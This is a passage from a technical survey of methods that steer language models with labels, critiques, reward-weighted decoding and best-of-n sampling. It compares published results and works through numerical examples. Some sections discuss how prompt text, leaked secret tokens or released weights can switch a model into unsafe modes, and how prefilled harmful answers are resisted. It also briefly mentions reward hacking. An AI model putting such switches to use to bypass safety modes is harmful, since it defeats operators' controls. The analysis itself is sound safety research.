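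Repeating the cycle of sampling and training makes rare, high-quality responses easier to learn from. Among 10,000 samples from the base model, only 80 belong to the top 1 in 125. In a loop that discards its old samples, each round of 10,000 supplies 2,000 examples for the top quantile. Lu and colleagues tested whether sampling from the latest model helps by always sampling from the original GPT-2 instead. Average maximum toxicity was then 0.291, compared with 0.194 for the full loop, and 18.3% of prompts had a toxic continuation, compared with 3.5%. Most of the remaining toxicity therefore disappeared only when the model trained on its own improved samples.

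### Written critiques instead of scores

Luo and colleagues conditioned a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-base, on written critiques instead of quantile tokens, which record only where a response ranked. They call this method a feedback-conditional policy. They argue that scores discard useful information. For example, a redundant but correct answer and a concise one full of typos might both get a score of 0.8.

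In the offline stage, the base model wrote eight answers to each problem. Luo and colleagues dropped problems where the answers were all right or all wrong, then chose one right and one wrong answer to each remaining problem. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote a critique of each answer, and the researchers trained the Qwen model to predict the answer from the problem and the critique.

In the online stage, the software put a favourable critique before each problem, and the model wrote four answers. GPT-5-nano then wrote a new critique of each answer, and the model trained on the answer with this critique in place of the favourable one. This relabelling let the model learn from its failures. If a request for "correct and clear" produced a muddled answer, the model learned to associate that answer with "muddled".

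The comparison methods were rejection fine-tuning, which trains only on correct answers, and GRPO, which used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores as rewards. Luo and colleagues trained separate models for mathematics and for general reasoning.

| Training method | Average of five mathematics tests | Average of three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 |
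| Critiques, offline stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Critiques, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Before the online stage, filtering slightly outperformed labelling, unlike in most of the pretraining experiments. Nearly all of the gain in mathematics came from the online stage. The final lead over GRPO in mathematics is too small to mean much. Two of the five tests are sets of 30 competition questions, so one more correct answer in either would raise the average by 0.67 points. The result also depended on the training schedule. With smaller batches of problems and one update per batch, the average was 35.3, below GRPO's.

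Luo and colleagues say their method works without verifiers, conversion to scores or data filtering, but their experiment used all three to some extent. They needed to know which answers were correct to choose the offline pairs, they discarded problems the model always or never solved, and they used numerical scores to identify the favourable critiques. The results show that critiques can replace scores in the training objective, but they don't yet show that a developer could do without correctness checks.

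The model learned what the critiques meant. After the offline stage, it correctly answered 68.5% of questions in MATH500, a set of competition problems, when conditioned on a wholly favourable critique, and 17.1% when conditioned on a wholly unfavourable one. Conditioning on a critique that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 22.7% to 74.3%. It also lowered accuracy to 53.9%, even though the critique described the answer as correct, because conditioning on a critique also reproduces other traits typical of the answers that received it.

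Requests for brevity made the online loop unstable. Answers shrank over successive rounds until Luo and colleagues removed critiques that mentioned length. The formula for repeated conditioning explains why. If a shorter answer is 20% more likely than a longer one to be called concise, ten rounds of asking for conciseness multiply its probability relative to the longer one by 6.2, whether or not the shorter answer is correct.

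GPT-5-nano gave GRPO's answers higher scores later in training, although they were no more accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that conditioning on critiques avoids reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scorer. But GRPO was trained to raise that score and did so without losing accuracy, so the higher scores are weak evidence of a problem with GRPO.

Independent researchers don't appear to have repeated the experiment. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained this way may learn to follow critiques even when the critiques are wrong, and add that no theory yet establishes when written feedback makes learning more efficient. Critique quality mattered somewhat in Luo and colleagues' own tests. The mathematics average fell from 35.3 to 32.8 when GPT-5-nano imitated casual users instead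 of professional reviewers.

### Several attributes at once

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, conditions a model on numerical ratings of several qualities. The ratings specify how much of each quality the user wants, which the model would have to infer from a critique. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a version built on Llama 2. A 13-billion-parameter model learned from human annotations to predict nine ratings of a response, such as its helpfulness, on a scale of 0 to 4. It then rated a dataset of conversations, and a 70-billion-parameter model learned to produce each response from the prompt and the ratings. A user can ask for a different mixture of qualities by changing the ratings, without retraining the model.

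For two labels *a* and *b*, Bayes' rule becomes

$$p(y \mid x, a, b) \propto p(y \mid x)\; p(a, b \mid x, y).$$

If the labels are graded and the raters assign them independently, the last factor splits into two exponentials. Conditioning on both labels then tilts the base distribution by a weighted sum of the two rewards, as KL-regularised RL does when a developer adds the rewards together.

SteerLM's training data came from existing datasets, so its prior is the text in those datasets rather than the starting model's own output. Training on this data could move the model far from the starting model. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that, in dialogue, SteerLM's text diverged from the starting model and had very high perplexity. The study used its own implementation of SteerLM, though, so the original might have drifted less.

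*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out another weakness in SteerLM, whose training includes no check on whether the generated responses have the requested ratings. SteerLM 2.0 adds a second stage in which the trained model writes several responses to each request, and a reward model estimates how likely each one is to receive the requested ratings. Bayes' rule combines these estimates with the base probabilities to give a target probability for each response, and training reduces the KL divergence between the model and that target. The reward model can correct the model where it has learned a label badly, provided that at least some of the samples have the requested ratings.

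*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts several reward scores in the prompt and trains a single model by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues report using about 10% of the GPU time of a multi-objective reinforcement learning method. A user who cares mostly about helpfulness and somewhat about harmlessness may not know which pair of scores to request, so the method calculates the scores from the user's preferences, aiming for responses that could not improve on one reward without losing some of another.

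*Steerable by Design* (2026), a study of conditional pretraining, used SteerLM's format for one of its baselines, a 2.8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 361,018 conversations with a list of attributes and levels in each prompt. Another baseline replaced the list with written instructions in the same style as those used at test time. The study acknowledges that this match favours the baseline over its own model, which had to respond to signals computed differently from those in its training.

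### When few examples have the requested combination

Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 training replies are brief and 2,000 are thorough. Because the two qualities conflict, perhaps only 10 replies are both, rather than the 400 or so we would expect if the qualities were unrelated. The exact posterior for "brief and thorough" consists of replies like those 10, but they make up only 0.1% of the training examples. When asked for both qualities, the model will draw mostly on the 1,990 replies that were only brief and the 1,990 that were only thorough. It may follow one label and ignore the other, or write something in between that satisfies neither.

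When a label contains many ratings, most of the combinations a user could request have no exact match in the training data, although the model can often generalise from similar examples. Nine ratings with five possible values each have almost two million combinations. In *HelpSteer*, training took 800 steps with 128 examples each and covered the data about twice, which implies roughly 51,000 different examples. Even if each had a different combination of ratings, they would cover less than 3% of the possible combinations.

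One precaution is to request only combinations of ratings that occur in the data. According to *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), Dong and colleagues drew their requests from recorded combinations in which one rating was at its maximum. This is safer than requesting the maximum on every attribute, a combination that may not occur in the data, but it limits the user to trade-offs already in the dataset.

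The alternative is to train on combinations deliberately, as Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) did for safety rules in *MOSAIC*. They left the weights of two Llama models unchanged and trained a few control tokens for each of five topics that an operator might want to restrict for children, such as gambling and alcohol. These tokens are learned vectors that don't correspond to words, and the software places them before the user's message. Five topics have 31 combinations, and the number roughly doubles with each new topic. The researchers therefore capped the number of examples for each combination size and divided them among the combinations of that size.

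The tokens worked together much more reliably after training on combinations of topics. When Peng and colleagues trained each topic's tokens separately and then used them together, the 8-billion-parameter model refused only around half of the restricted requests with two topics active, and a third with three. Those are the rates one would expect if only one topic's tokens had any effect, which is how Peng and colleagues explain the failure. After joint training with five tokens per topic, the model refused at least 99.8% of restricted requests, whether one topic was active or four.

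MOSAIC also refused few of the requests it should have answered, 4.3% with one topic active and 1.8% with four. Peng and colleagues penalised the KL divergence between the model's predictions without the tokens and with them, but only for harmless requests, where the tokens should have no effect. Quark's penalty compares the same two kinds of distribution in the same order, but it applies to every sample and so also weakens the intended steering. A written instruction listing the restricted topics did much worse than MOSAIC, with refusals of restricted requests falling from 76.7% for one topic to 44.5% for four.

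MOSAIC's task is easier than SteerLM's in that its rules don't conflict. If gambling is restricted, the model should refuse a request about it whether or not alcohol is also restricted. The experiments also used a single refusal template and 3,000 requests in total, so they provide little evidence about combining qualities such as brevity and thoroughness.

### Labels as switches

A model that has learned what "bad" means can produce bad text on request. An unfavourable critique cut the accuracy of Luo and colleagues' model far below the base model's 63.8%. The same critiques made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the base model with conventional instruction training. If a label consists of ordinary words in the prompt, anyone who can add text to the prompt may be able to change the label.

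In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one 8-billion-parameter model to give constructive and safe answers, to refuse, or to answer without safety restrictions. The operator's server selects the mode by adding a secret token. On English test prompts, the model gave constructive answers 95.8% of the time in the constructive mode and refused 88.6% of the time in the refusal mode. The unrestricted mode, which is for internal safety testing, was less reliable. It produced unsafe answers about two-thirds of the time, partly because some test prompts were harmless.

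Including unsafe answers in the training data seems to have made the model's constructive mode safer. Si and colleagues scored each response from 0 for unsafe to 100 for safe and helpful, with 50 for a refusal. A model trained only on constructive answers averaged 93.0, while a model trained on constructive answers, unsafe answers and refusals averaged 97.6 in its constructive mode. This agrees with the pretraining evidence that a model can learn from labelled bad text. However, the second model also trained on three times as many safety examples, and the scores came from Si and colleagues' own classifier.

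Si and colleagues also tested what happens when the label is wrong or missing. A version of the model trained on both English and Chinese safety policies scored 97.5 in English with the correct tokens, 90.8 with random ones and 94.0 with no system prompt. The original model scored 78.3. Without the right token, then, the model becomes somewhat less safe but doesn't enter the unrestricted mode. The test covers only mistakes and guesses, and the model has no such protection if the token leaks. They say operators should guard the token like a confidential system prompt.

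MOSAIC has the opposite default. Its tokens add restrictions, so if the software omits them, the model answers as it did before. This suits an operator who wants different rules for adults and children, but if the software fails to identify a child, the restrictions meant for children don't apply. In both systems, safety depends on the software that chooses the label and on the model's training.

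Anyone who downloads a model's released weights can choose which reward label to condition on. Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the vectors for Quark's low-reward tokens before release, so that nobody can request the worst quantiles directly. They acknowledge that this would not fully remove the behaviour. The rest of the network is unchanged, and MOSAIC shows that training a few new vectors can be enough to redirect a model whose weights stay fixed.

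## Reweighting each next token during decoding

Labels work only on a model that has learned them. A developer who cannot retrain a model but can read its next-token probabilities can instead use reward-weighted decoding, which changes those probabilities during generation.

Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the factor that steering applies to a finished response: *p*(good | *x*, *y*) for a label, or exp(*r*/β) for exponential tilting. The prefix value is the average of this factor over all the ways the base model might finish the text *y*<sub>≤*t*</sub>:

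$$V(y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x,y) \mid x, y_{\le t}\big].$$

Steering multiplies the probability of each beginning by its prefix value, apart from rescaling, so the earlier token formula for a label holds for any factor:

$$p_f(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the software only has to multiply each token's probability by the value of the prefix ending in that token, then rescale the results to sum to 1.

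Suppose a reply starts with "Sure" or "Well", each with probability 0.5. The base model goes on to write a good reply 20% of the time after "Sure" and 60% of the time after "Well", so the prefix values are 0.2 and 0.6. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 0.4, the overall probability of a good reply. Dividing by 0.4 gives the exact posterior, 0.25 for "Sure" and 0.75 for "Well". A label-conditioned model has learned the prefix values implicitly. When asked for a good reply, it raises the probability of "Well" from 0.5 to 0.75, a factor of 1.5, which equals the prefix value of 0.6 divided by 0.4.

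A decoder that only blocks bad endings doesn't look ahead in this way. Neither "Sure" nor "Well" is bad in itself, so both keep a probability of 0.5. Every finished reply is then good, but twice as many begin with "Sure" as under the posterior. The KL divergence from the base distribution is 1.06 nats, compared with 0.92 for the posterior, so the decoder changes the model's distribution more than necessary. If an opening had no good continuation, the decoder could still choose it and then have no allowed way to finish the reply.

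### Training a classifier on unfinished text

A classifier can learn the prefix value from labeled finished texts. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) cuts each text at every token and gives each resulting prefix the label of the finished text. If half the texts with a certain opening are formal, the best prediction for that opening is 0.5. During decoding, *FUDGE* runs the classifier on the 200 most probable next tokens and applies the exact rule to those.

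Yang and Klein tested this on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. GPT-2 medium received the first line and had to write a second one in iambic pentameter that rhymed and ended a sentence. They sampled 10 million texts from the model and trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, then multiplied their predictions during decoding. In one couplet, the second line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. The model wrote "pretty" before "clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable instead of the eighth.

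FUDGE met all three requirements 44% of the time, and the original model never did. A version of GPT-2 medium fine-tuned with labels for the same three properties, which is conditional training, met them 21% of the time. The training samples contained almost no correct couplets, so the fine-tuned model had few examples of the requested combination, while FUDGE could learn each property from the texts that had it. FUDGE's text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 70.9, compared with 55.8 for the fine-tuned model and 44.3 for the original. A rule-based checker measured success, and Shakespeare's lines passed it only 45% of the time.

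Yang and Klein note that a decoder with hard rules could have succeeded at this task every time, because software can immediately detect a broken metre or rhyme. No such check exists for qualities like formality or politeness, which depend on the whole text.

### Using small language models as scorers

FUDGE needs a separate score for each candidate token. GeDi, which Krause and colleagues introduced in 2020, gets the scores for the whole vocabulary together from small language models conditioned on a good and a bad label. Bayes' rule turns their predictions into a prefix value:

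$$p(\text{good} \mid y_{\le t}) = \frac{p(\text{good})\,p(y_{\le t} \mid \text{good})}{p(\text{good})\,p(y_{\le t} \mid \text{good}) + p(\text{bad})\,p(y_{\le t} \mid \text{bad})}.$$

In the example above, 40% of replies are good, and "Sure" starts 25% of the good ones and 67% of the bad ones. The formula gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, which is correct. With real models, the formula gives the base model's prefix value only if the small models continue text as the base model does.

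DExperts, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a model of good text and a model of bad text. It multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of the token's probability under the good-text model to its probability under the bad-text model. This ratio measures how much the token changes the *odds* of a good response, not the probability. The odds are 0.25 after "Sure" and 1.5 after "Well", so DExperts would give the two words probabilities of 0.14 and 0.86. Even with perfect models, DExperts therefore steers more strongly than conditioning on the label, unless the developer reduces the ratio's weight.

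Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, tested all three methods on GPT-2 medium. They asked for positive continuations of "My dog died" and "The food is awful". For each method, they chose the steering weight that best balanced positivity and fluency. They measured positivity with a classifier trained on film reviews.

| Method | Positivity, unsteered | Positivity, steered | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, steered | Human fluency rating (1–5) |
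|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 27.0% | 52.3% | 58.0 | 59.5 | 3.20 |
| GeDi | 24.9% | 55.2% | 45.6 | 53.8 | 2.88 |
| DExperts | 24.9% | 64.7% | 45.6 | 59.4 | 3.46 |

The unsteered figures differ because FUDGE sampled from the 200 most probable tokens and the others from the top 100. Most of FUDGE's high perplexity therefore comes from the sampling rather than the steering. GeDi's small models were trained on the same film review dataset as the classifier, which may have helped its score. The ranking is tentative because each setting had only 100 texts.

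At higher weights, all these methods produced less fluent text. Gu and colleagues attribute this to steering at the wrong moments. In one of their examples, an older method steering towards military topics wrote that the potato was "one of the world's first war weapons". They added a regulator that weakens the steering where the base model gives little probability to words on the requested theme. The regulator raised FUDGE's positivity to 58.4% and slightly lowered its perplexity, to 58.3. The exact rule would not need a regulator, because a token that leaves the prefix value unchanged keeps its base probability. The improvement therefore suggests that the learned scores are inaccurate at many positions, and that a large weight magnifies the errors.

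### Predicting the reward of the finished text

When the target is a numerical reward, the scorer can be a reward model trained to predict the final score from a prefix. For *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) trained GPT-2 small, which has just over 100 million parameters, on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity. They trained it to predict the finished comment's rating from every prefix, giving later prefixes more weight. Because the model processes text in one direction only, the software can store its computations for earlier tokens and process just the new one.

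The method, called RAD, multiplies the probabilities of the most likely tokens by the exponential of a constant times the predicted reward. Deng and Raffel found that RAD traded off toxicity and fluency better than other decoding methods, including GeDi and DExperts, on the detoxification test that Lu and colleagues used for Quark. It roughly matched Quark and PPO, which retrain the model. On sentiment, it was again comparable to those two, which had the advantage of being trained against the classifier that scored the test. RAD had some advantage too, because its reward model was trained partly on the same reviews as that classifier.

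The added computation depends on the size of the scorer relative to the base model. Deng and Raffel calculate that steering GPT-2 large with GPT-2 small multiplies the computation by 3.4 for RAD, 3.0 for DExperts and 1.9 for GeDi. When the base model is LLaMA 65B, which is about 500 times larger than the scorer, computation increases by only 3%, 2% and 1%, respectively. These figures exclude the time and memory needed to store and copy the scorer's intermediate results for each candidate. Deng and Raffel acknowledge that this storing and copying reduces speed.

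Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, also multiply each token's probability by the exponential of an expected reward. They train the scorer that predicts this reward in one of two ways. The first, as in FUDGE, samples complete responses from the base model and uses the final reward as the target for every prefix. The second, CD-Q, sets each prefix's target to the average of the scorer's own predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and uses the true reward only at the end of the response. CD-Q can learn from responses that the base model didn't write.

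RAD and Controlled Decoding both take the exponential of an average reward, whereas exponential tilting requires the average of the exponential. The difference matters when an opening has a few excellent continuations and many poor ones. In the four-response example, suppose again that A and D share a first word, and B and C share another. The expected reward is 0.27 after the word shared by A and D, and 1.33 after the other. With β at 1, using these averages gives the word shared by A and D a probability of 0.30, while the exact rule gives it 0.44. D, the best response, therefore comes up 20% of the time instead of 29%.

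The expected reward is what the base model would earn on average if steering stopped after the next token. But steering continues and can make rare good endings more likely, so an opening that occasionally leads to one is worth more than its expected reward. By the earlier proof, β log *V* is the highest value of reward minus KL penalty that steering can achieve from that point. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level objective is more restrictive than the one RLHF uses for whole responses.

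Mudgal and colleagues first tested token-by-token control by rewarding longer replies from a small version of Google's PaLM 2. At a given KL divergence, it did better than direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It gave little improvement in helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by a larger PaLM 2 model. The scorers may have been too weak for the task. Given two finished responses, they gave the higher score to the one people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the original reward model and 50% for guessing.

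Control worked better when Mudgal and colleagues used the scorer less often. They drew several continuations of up to 32 tokens, kept the one with the highest prefix value, and repeated this until the response was complete. On the length task, choosing among six continuations at a time with CD-Q gave about the same result as choosing among 50 complete responses. The scorers also worked with larger PaLM 2 models without being retrained. In theory a prefix value is specific to one base model, but related models probably continue text in similar ways.

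### Reward models that score every token at once

A language model already outputs a number for every possible next token, and Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, use one as the reward model. They define the reward of a response as the sum of its log-probabilities under this second model, π<sub>r</sub>, and train it on people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. The next-token rule becomes

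$$\tilde p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta},$$

so each token takes one pass through each model, however many candidates there are. In an example about handling disagreement, a model trained on harmlessness gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel".

Xu and colleagues prove that this form of reward can represent any preferences that an ordinary reward model can. Bradley–Terry depends only on differences between rewards, so they can subtract the same amount from the reward of every response to a prompt, chosen so that exp(*r*) becomes a probability distribution. But the proof applies to whole responses, and rescaling at each token generally gives a different distribution, as it does with a guidance weight.

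For the four responses, normalizing exp(*r*) gives A, B, C and D reward-model probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. The word that A and D share then has a reward-model probability of 0.68, which doesn't account for how rarely the base model continues from that word to D. With β at 1, the token rule gives the word a probability of 0.72 instead of the exact rule's 0.44, and D comes up 48% of the time instead of 29%. A different π<sub>r</sub> could make the token rule exact, but training on comparisons of complete responses isn't designed to produce one.

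Xu and colleagues report that GenARM matches DPO and outperforms earlier decoding methods, and that a 7-billion-parameter reward model can steer a 70-billion-parameter base model. To handle several goals, they train a separate reward model for each and let the user set the exponents. *PARM* (2025) uses one reward model and combines parts of its parameters according to the user's priorities, and *UniARM* (2026) extends this approach.

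A model trained with DPO can supply the score itself. If training had reached the tilted distribution exactly, the trained model's probability for a token divided by the starting model's probability would be the ratio of prefix values in the exact rule. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) discards tokens that are much less likely under the DPO model than its most likely token, then chooses the remaining token with the highest ratio. This maximises the gain at each step instead of sampling from the tilted distribution.

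The experiments covered six preference datasets and four models, with a reward model as the judge. With one of the Llama models on the UltraFeedback dataset, alignment-aware decoding had an average reward of 2.21. Always taking the DPO model's most probable token gave 0.68, and choosing the better of two complete responses, which needs similar computation, gave 0.85. Emulated fine-tuning, an earlier method that uses the same kind of ratio as a token-level reward, gave 1.04. Alignment-aware decoding had the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but its win rate against emulated fine-tuning ranged from 52% to 89%. These results show that ordinary decoding leaves some of the reward learned in DPO unused, but not whether human readers would see the same improvement.

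### Errors in scoring unfinished text

ARGS (Khanov and colleagues, 2024) applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text without training it on prefixes. The reward model was trained only on complete responses, so it may score "Sure, the first step is" as a reply that breaks off after five words. Training on complete responses doesn't constrain the scores of such fragments. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Rashid's group showing that these scores can be arbitrary.

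That group's own remedy, PARGS, trains a reward model on prefixes and assumes that the beginning of a preferred response is better than the beginning of a rejected one. Rashid and colleagues now give a counterexample. Suppose the best response beats a mediocre one, which beats two bad ones. If the best response and the two bad ones share an opening, that opening is preferred in one comparison and rejected in two. PARGS then learns to prefer the mediocre response's opening, even with unlimited training.

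Rashid and colleagues give a second counterexample to Controlled Decoding. One opening leads equally often to a response with reward 6 and one with reward −6, so its expected reward is 0. Another always leads to a reward of 4, so Controlled Decoding scores it higher, although the best response begins with the first opening. They conclude that a prefix score should not depend on the base model.

This conclusion is right for someone who wants only the best response. But exponential tilting depends on the base model and can favour either opening. With β at 1, the prefix value is about 202 for the first opening and 55 for the second, so the exact rule agrees with Rashid and colleagues. Above a β of about 3, the second, safer opening has the higher prefix value.

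Their method, FaRMA, scores each prefix by its best possible completion. In the earlier example, both "Sure" and "Well" can lead to a good reply, so a perfect scorer of this kind would leave both at 0.5. This is the same mistake as blocking only bad endings. FaRMA is faster, though, because it scores all next tokens in one call. On a summarisation dataset, Rashid and colleagues measured an average generation time of 2.99 seconds, compared with 19.4 seconds for methods that call the reward model for each candidate.

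Tests of these methods have given mixed results. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q on a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using 1,024 prompts from a safety dataset. According to separate reward and cost models, all three made responses less harmful but also less helpful than the unsteered model's. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, CD-Q did much better, but ARGS and PARGS remained poor on helpfulness. Chittepu and colleagues attribute CD-Q's lead to its more principled prefix scores. This fits the theory, but they didn't run a test that changed only the scoring, and they had to write their own version of CD-Q.

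ARGS did better in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026). With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a strong recent reward model, it raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a science test, from 84% to 92%. Helpfulness, as rated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 8.03 to 8.12. A reward model trained on complete responses can evidently give useful guidance on fragments, at least when both models are good, though its training doesn't guarantee this.

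### Safety limits and reward gradients

A developer who wants helpful responses within a limit on harm has to decide how much weight to give each. Chittepu and colleagues calculate that weight from the limit. Their objective maximises reward minus the KL penalty, subject to the average harm score, or cost *c*, staying at or below a budget τ. The best distribution is the base distribution tilted by

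$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y),$$

where λ is the price of one unit of harm. Raising λ never increases the average cost, so the software can find the smallest price that meets the budget by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. It estimates the cost at each price from responses sampled on a small set of prompts.

Suppose D is the only harmful response in the four-response example, with a harm score of 1, and the developer will accept harm in up to 10% of responses. With β at 1, reweighting by reward alone gives D a probability of 29%. Subtracting a penalty of 1.32 per unit of harm lowers D's effective reward from 3 to 1.68 and its probability to 10%. The 10% limit applies to the average across prompts, so individual prompts can still exceed it.

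The calculation assumes that the decoder samples whole responses from the tilted distribution, which token-by-token methods don't do, for the reasons above. Chittepu and colleagues describe their calculated λ as a heuristic for those methods. In their tests, CD-Q became less harmful as λ rose, but using the calculated value didn't guarantee that it met the harm budget, so a developer would have to measure the harm in the decoder's output.

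Lin and Zhang's method, GGRO, uses the reward model to suggest tokens as well as to score them. It measures the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. At high-entropy points, it inserts a "nudging" token chosen using the reward model's gradient, which estimates how small changes to the text would affect the reward. The base model then continues until the next high-entropy point. GGRO repeats this several times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward.

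Because the inserted token comes from the gradient, GGRO can produce text that the base model would rarely generate. This helps when an attacker has already written the start of a harmful answer and the model is likely to continue it. In that test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced harmful answers 54.0% of the time when unsteered and 43.1% with ARGS. Lin and Zhang report that GGRO is competitive with or better than earlier decoding methods overall, with its largest gains under such attacks. Gradients can also damage the text. SEA, an earlier method that applies them directly to the model's token scores, reduced harmful answers to 42.2% but lowered the helpfulness rating from 8.03 to 7.34. Neither GGRO nor SEA samples from the reweighted distribution, so the KL results derived earlier don't apply to them.

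### Guidance without a separate scorer

Classifier-free guidance scores each next token by comparing the language model's own predictions with and without a condition. When the condition is a label, the ratio of the two predictions equals the ratio of prefix values, so a guidance weight of 1 gives the exact rule if the predictions are accurate. The method needs no separately trained scorer, but the model must already respond to the condition.

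At other weights, token-by-token guidance gives different probabilities from the whole-response formula, even for a threshold label. In the example with "Sure" and "Well", each finished reply is either good or bad, so the whole-response formula gives "Sure" a probability of 0.25 at any weight above zero. With a weight of 2, token-by-token guidance gives "Sure" 0.25²/0.5 and "Well" 0.75²/0.5, which become 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling. This may be another reason Frans and colleagues found that the weight mattered for a threshold label.

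The best weight may also change as the text develops. Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026) studied this in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, using LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model. In their setup, the model started with a row of blanks and filled in the tokens it was most confident about over 60 steps. The researchers left the model unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train a small network to choose the guidance strength during generation. They then averaged the network's choices into one fixed schedule for each task.

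The tasks included shortening a sentence to 40–80% of its length and rewriting a negative review as a positive one. The table shows constant guidance at the best strength found for each task.

| Guidance schedule | Length target met | Perplexity (length task) | Review became positive | Perplexity (review task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 76.0% | 301.9 | 32.8% | 137.2 |
| Rising (cosine curve) | 87.2% | 378.9 | 38.2% | 326.2 |
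| Falling (cosine curve) | 63.2% | 398.9 | 26.0% | 95.4 |
| Strongest in the middle | 78.0% | 294.7 | 38.6% | 163.1 |
| Learned | 92.8% | 205.6 | 40.2% | 110.1 |

The gain on length is large, but on a task that required ten given keywords in one sentence, the learned schedule succeeded 74.6% of the time and the best hand-designed one 73.8%, a difference of four sentences in 500. The learned schedule also did worse on some measures. When turning positive reviews negative, it preserved 67.2% of the content, while a steadily rising schedule preserved 74.6%. Zhou and Van de Cruys trained the learned schedule on a combination of the same kinds of measures that they report, but only tuned the settings of the other schedules, which gave the learned one an advantage.

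For length and keywords, the learned schedules made guidance strongest in the early to middle steps, when the sentence was taking shape. For sentiment, guidance started strong and then weakened. Zhou and Van de Cruys didn't give the network rewards for partly finished text, because most tokens are still blank in the early steps and the final quality is hard to predict from the rest. A prefix scorer has the same limitation at the start of a response, where even a perfect prediction may be close to the average for the prompt.

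## Drawing whole responses and selecting by score

A finished response is easier to score than a partial one. A developer can draw several whole responses from the base model, without changing its next-token probabilities, and use their scores to choose which one to return.

The simplest procedure is rejection sampling. The software draws a response, returns it if it gets the label "good", and otherwise discards it and draws again. Each draw produces the response *y* with the label "good" with probability *p*(*y* | *x*) *p*(good | *x*, *y*). Draws are independent, so the returned response follows these probabilities rescaled to sum to one, which is exactly the label-conditioned distribution. Each draw succeeds with probability *p*(good | *x*), so the procedure needs 1/*p*(good | *x*) draws on average.

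In the four-response example, a fifth of responses have a reward of at least 2, so finding one takes five draws on average. For a graded label, the software accepts each response with probability exp((*r* − *r*<sub>max</sub>)/β). This samples exactly from the tilted distribution and takes an average of 5.9 draws when β is 1 and 13 when β is ½.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that when responses are drawn until one meets a score threshold, the KL divergence from the base distribution is the logarithm of the average number of draws. They also show how to estimate this divergence without knowing any probabilities. If sampling stops at draw *M*, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*M* − 1) equals the KL divergence on average.

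Rejection sampling takes an unpredictable number of draws. Even the threshold that takes five draws on average needs more than ten about 11% of the time. If the base model never produces a response that meets the standard, sampling never ends. Exponential tilting also requires knowing the highest possible reward, which is usually unavailable for a learned reward model.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n fixes the cost in advance. The software draws *n* responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Let *F*(*y*) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than *y*, and *F*⁻(*y*) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same reward, best-of-n returns *y* with probability

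$$p_n(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^{-}(y)^n.$$

For C and *n* = 4, all four draws score 2 or less with probability 0.95⁴, or 0.815, and all four score 1 or less with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.410. The difference, 0.405, is the chance that C is the best of the four.

| Method | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL from base | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection, tilt with β = 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.76 | 0.53 | 5.9 |
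| Best-of-4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.405 | 0.185 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 4 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.031 | 0.296 | 0.446 | 0.226 | 1.87 | 0.74 | 5 |
| Rejection, reward of at least 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 2.25 | 1.61 | 5 |
| Best-of-14 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.444 | 0.512 | 2.47 | 1.59 | 14 |

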